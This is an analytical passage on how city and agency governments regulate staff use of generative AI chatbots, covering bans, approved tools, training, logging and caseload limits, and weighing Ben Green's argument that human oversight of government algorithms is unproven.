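A default ban, like the ones in Ireland and the Netherlands, at least makes an agency assess a tool before its staff start using it. Mark Headd, a former government technology official, argued against blanket bans in a 2023 opinion article for GovLoop, *Banning Generative AI Won't Work*. In 2004 Headd worked for the state of Delaware, which banned wi-fi routers in its offices. A colleague who drove around the capital in the evenings with a detector found forbidden routers every time. The state later stopped the patrols and told agencies how to install routers safely.

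The story shows that some offices broke the ban, but not that most did. If the colleague passed 50 offices on each run and only 5 percent of them had a router, he would have found at least one on 92 percent of his runs. More importantly, Headd says a ban encourages people to hide a useful technology because they fear losing it. A phone is also much easier to hide than a router.

*Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (Sanford, 2026) reports that Seattle city employees had no permission to use ChatGPT, but that chat logs show some of them using it anyway, mainly for emails, presentations and grant applications. We don't know how many of their colleagues obeyed.

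To find out whether a ban works, an agency would have to compare what staff did before and after it. The child protection department in Victoria knew how many employees had opened ChatGPT before its regulator ordered it to block the site. But after the block, the count on the office network would fall close to zero even if all of them had switched to using it on their phones. The department would learn more by checking court reports from before and after the block for signs of AI writing.

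### Permitting with guidance

Boston was early to permit AI use. *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023), written by the city's chief information officer, encouraged city employees to try chatbots for themselves. It told them to check the output, disclose their use of AI and keep private information out of their prompts, and it gave a reason for each instruction. For example, employees should disclose even minimal use because this builds trust and might help others catch errors. Employees who needed to work with sensitive data could ask the technology department for a secure tool, so they had a legitimate alternative to breaking the rule.

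The guidelines handle purpose well and give employees a lot of freedom, but some of the advice was hard to follow under time pressure. For example, employees who planned to base a decision on an AI summary were also supposed to read the entire document, which is sound advice but removes much of the reason for having a summary.

The City of Boston once let employees choose their own chatbots, but its current policy, last revised in March 2026, bars them from using any AI tool for city work that is not on the city's list. It also forbids some uses of generative AI outright, such as deciding who is eligible for a benefit. The main text does not generally require employees to label AI writing. Apolitical describes Boston's approach as a "middle path" between prohibiting AI and fully embracing it, which is a fair description of the policy as a whole but not of its ban on outside chatbots.

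Garces said from the start that policies and standards should replace the 2023 guidelines, so the change doesn't prove that the guidelines failed. Boston does not appear to have published a comparison of employees' behavior under the old and new rules. The City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a spring 2025 staff survey in which about six in ten respondents had tried generative AI and one in four used it weekly at work. The published results don't show whether respondents checked the output or disclosed their use of AI. The survey also left out the police, fire service, schools, public health and libraries, where many of the city's frontline officials work.

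Bellingham was still permissive in August 2025. It encouraged staff to use Microsoft Copilot but let them choose other chatbots. Don Burdick, the city's IT director, told Sanford that the industry was changing too fast for tight control to be productive, and that the city wanted staff to explore AI while remaining "skeptical and humble". An advantage of such a policy is that staff have less reason to hide their AI use, so more of it ends up in the city's records.

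It does little to prevent misuse like the tilted contract requirements that KNKX reported in Bellingham, though a stricter AI policy might not have prevented those either.

### Supplying one approved tool

Everett now requires its staff to use Copilot, which the city supplies, and to get an exemption for ChatGPT or any other chatbot. Chris Fadden, the city's IT director, said Copilot had more safeguards, and the government version runs on servers in the United States. The rule is easy to follow because employees only have to remember one name. If the city records exemption requests, it will also learn what Copilot can't do.

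The main objection is that an approved tool may be worse than the one it replaces. The European public servants whom Mikalef and colleagues interviewed often found this. Their employers, unsure what data protection law allowed, tended to restrict official tools to public or non-sensitive information. One data scientist said the law is hard to apply because a generative AI tool could process any data its users can access.

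Restrictions like Derbyshire's make a tool far less useful for casework. Boston's rule is more practical. City employees may enter any kind of data into tools the city has developed, but only data of low or medium sensitivity into approved commercial tools. Marta could draft Mr Hale's letter in a city-developed tool using his whole file. To use a commercial tool, she would have to look up how the city classifies his data, which is easier than deciding for herself what "sensitive" means.

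Seattle is a promising place to test whether an approved tool reduces unapproved use. The city first gave Copilot to 500 employees, and the 185 who answered a survey reported saving an average of two and a half hours a week. If the other 315 saved nothing, the average for the whole group would be about 55 minutes. Sanford's account of the results covers productivity and the tasks Copilot was good for, but not whether employees checked its output or stopped using ChatGPT.

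Katie Wilson, who became mayor in January 2026, paused Seattle's wider rollout. *Seattle approves Copilot for city staff* (Andrews, 2026) reports that in May she gave all city employees access to Copilot Chat and announced that the city would block AI tools it had not approved. Combining the two makes sense because staff who lose their usual chatbot then have an approved alternative. But if unapproved use falls, it will be hard to tell whether the new tool or the block was responsible. Seattle could have learned more by giving some departments Copilot a few months before blocking unapproved tools.

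### Training and help from colleagues

Boston's employees must complete a course before they get access to the city's AI tools. This rule is easy to enforce, but it guarantees only that everyone with access has taken the course. The city's survey suggests that the course would be more useful with live sessions, which respondents preferred to studying at their own pace, and one-to-one support, which many said they would value. Forty-two percent reported lower confidence in using new digital tools, so a course that only lists the risks may leave them unsure how to follow the policy.

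In Everett, a group of employees from various departments meets weekly to learn about AI, and these "AI champions" then help their colleagues. Officials learn what a rule means by watching one another, but they can pick up bad habits just as easily. An enthusiastic champion may also be better at showing colleagues how to save time with AI than at persuading them to check its output.

Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. Mikalef and colleagues report that administrations that support peer learning and continuous training tend to be more successful at adopting generative AI, but staff who adopt a tool enthusiastically can still break the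 rules on using it.

Neither Boston nor Everett appears to have published a test of whether its training changed what staff do. A city could run one cheaply by giving employees several drafts with known mistakes before the course and several more a few months later. If they didn't catch more mistakes the second time, the city would need to change the course or rely on something else.

### Logging AI use automatically

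An agency can spare officials from having to record their AI use by having its approved tool save every prompt and draft. Officials then don't have to decide whether a grammar correction counts as use, and a busy caseworker can't forget to make an entry. Mikalef and colleagues note that more advanced administrations invest in secure platforms, which also let them audit and trace what the AI produced.

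Logs are more useful for detecting skipped checks than for confirming that officials checked properly. If Marta's assistant finishes a draft at 10:02 and she sends it at 10:03, she can hardly have compared the reason, the rule and the deadline with their sources. If she sends it at 10:17, she may have checked everything or been away from her desk. The log would be more informative if it also showed whether she opened the regulation and what she changed in the draft. Even then, somebody would have to compare a sample of her letters with the files to find out whether the letters were right.

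Close monitoring could make officials less cooperative, as Brayne and Christin found among police and court staff. If the county ranked its caseworkers by how long they spent checking, some would leave letters open on their screens while they did something else. Others would go back to using their phones, which the county can't log. The county could reduce this risk by using the logs mainly to trace errors and estimate how common they are, but only if staff trusted it not to use the logs for discipline.

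More logging will not fix the lack of monitoring that the OECD found unless someone has time to read the logs. Seattle plans to audit its AI tools and publish a register showing how departments use and govern them. If the audits cover individual letters and decisions as well as the software, they could reveal a good deal about how staff behave.

### Requiring officials to give reasons

Some agencies require officials to justify rejecting a tool's advice. Green includes written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. The evidence from Allegheny County and Kentucky does not show how much the duty to explain changed what officials did.

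This design makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing, so an agency that wants independent judgement should instead ask officials to explain a random sample of all their decisions. This need not take long. If Marta handled 90 claims a week and had to explain one in ten, at three minutes each, she would spend 27 minutes a week on explanations.

Officials can also write down their own view before they see the tool's. Green cites experiments in which prompts of this kind, known as cognitive forcing functions, improved how people worked with algorithms. Marta would write "refuse, one pay slip missing" before she opened the draft. If the assistant then added that Mr Hale's income was too high, she would be more likely to notice that this was not her reason.

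But people can become attached to an opinion once they have written it down, and a caseworker who is prejudiced against an applicant would record her first impression before seeing any output that might contradict it. The method therefore seems better suited to letters, where the official should know the reason before the AI writes anything, than to risk scores, which are meant to give her new information.

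### How much time a check needs

Officials can't follow even a well-written duty to review if they have too many cases. Suppose a case takes Marta 30 minutes by hand. With the county's assistant, it takes her 20 minutes: 5 to produce a draft and 15 to check it. If she has 30 hours a week for casework, she can finish 60 cases by hand, or 90 with the assistant while still checking every draft.

Now suppose her managers see how quickly the drafts appear and set a quota of 180 cases a week, which gives her 10 minutes for each case. Producing the draft takes 5 minutes, so she has 5 left for a check that takes 15.

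| Cases per week | Minutes per case | Minutes left for checking | Share of drafts she can check fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 25 | All |
| 90 | 20 | 15 | All |
| 120 | 15 | 10 | Two-thirds |
| 180 | 10 | 5 | One-third |

With 180 cases, Marta can check 60 letters properly and send the other 120 unread, or she can hurry through all of them. Suppose 5 percent of the drafts, or 9 a week, contain a serious error and a full check always finds it. If she fully checks a random third of the letters, about 6 of the 9 errors will reach applicants each week. The county's records could still show "output reviewed" ticked for all 180 letters.

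Even a quota of 90 is too high if some drafts are unusable. Marta spends 50 minutes on a case when she checks the draft, rejects it and does the case by hand. If this happens with one draft in ten, her average rises to 23 minutes per case, and she can finish only 78 cases a week. A quota of 90 would then pressure her to accept drafts she ought to reject. If she had to reject a third of them, the assistant would save her no time.

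Managers might reply that applicants can't wait. If 180 people apply every week and Marta decides 90 cases, the other half join a queue, and a late rent payment can do as much harm as a wrong letter. The county could hire another caseworker or make the checks faster. If the assistant displayed the regulation next to the deadline and the pay slips next to the reason for refusal, Marta might be able to check both in 5 minutes. She could then barely manage 180 cases, as long as she never had to reject a draft. If neither is possible, the county should at least decide which letters get a shorter check, so that Marta doesn't have to make that choice alone and tick the box as if she had done the full check.

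Even a well-trained official can't do a 15-minute check in 5 minutes. But more time would not guarantee better checks. An official who has stopped expecting errors may use the extra minutes for something else, and one who doesn't know the rules may read a wrong answer carefully and still accept it.

### Whether agencies should first prove that oversight works

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments rely on human oversight without good evidence that it works. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

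Green finds all three approaches inadequate. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. Giving officials real discretion may not help much, because most of the studies he cites found that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it precisely. Officials are generally supposed to understand the tool and consider all the relevant information, but Green argues that explanations often fail to improve people's judgement and that officials tend to focus on whatever the algorithm emphasises.

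He also argues that an oversight duty can do harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts the blame from the leaders who chose it to the official who used it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Similarly, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

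Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a high-stakes decision before they use one. He would give the algorithm a smaller role if it is less reliable or if the decision depends more on individual circumstances. The agency would then test how people work with the tool, preferably with members of the public first and then with practitioners. It could go ahead only if the tool improved human decisions, people could perform the oversight expected of them, and the public or an elected body approved the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

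The American memorandum of 2025 moved a little in this direction by requiring federal agencies to test high-impact tools in advance. But an agency can learn how often a tool is wrong without learning whether its caseworkers would notice the errors, something Green considers just as important to know.

The main reply to Green is that people still correct errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, as Green mentions, and staff in Everett and Bellingham corrected most of the errors that Sanford found in ChatGPT's drafts. These examples suggest that the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, and that an agency should test its own officials on its own task. They don't refute Green's proposal, because he doesn't want algorithms to decide alone.

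Green's two conditions for approving a tool can also conflict. In the Los Angeles experiment, the chatbot improved caseworkers' decisions even though they oversaw it poorly. An agency that insisted on both conditions would have to reject the chatbot and accept more mistakes. It might do better to use the chatbot for questions that caseworkers find hard and have experts audit a sample of the answers, rather than rely mainly on caseworkers to catch its errors.

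Approval before use is also harder to apply to chatbots than to the risk scores that Green mostly had in mind. Suppliers often replace the underlying model, so a test can quickly go out of date. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring a tool after they adopt it, which would help, but a city council can't vote on every update. A slow approval process also leaves staff with the free chatbot on their phones, which no council has tested. A county could limit this problem by first approving the assistant for a small group of caseworkers and a single type of letter, and checking all their letters during the trial.

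The trial would have to resemble the job that officials will do. If Marta's county shows that caseworkers catch errors when they have 15 minutes for each letter and then sets a quota of 180 cases, the result no longer applies. The county should therefore specify the maximum caseload in its approval and repeat the trial before raising that limit.
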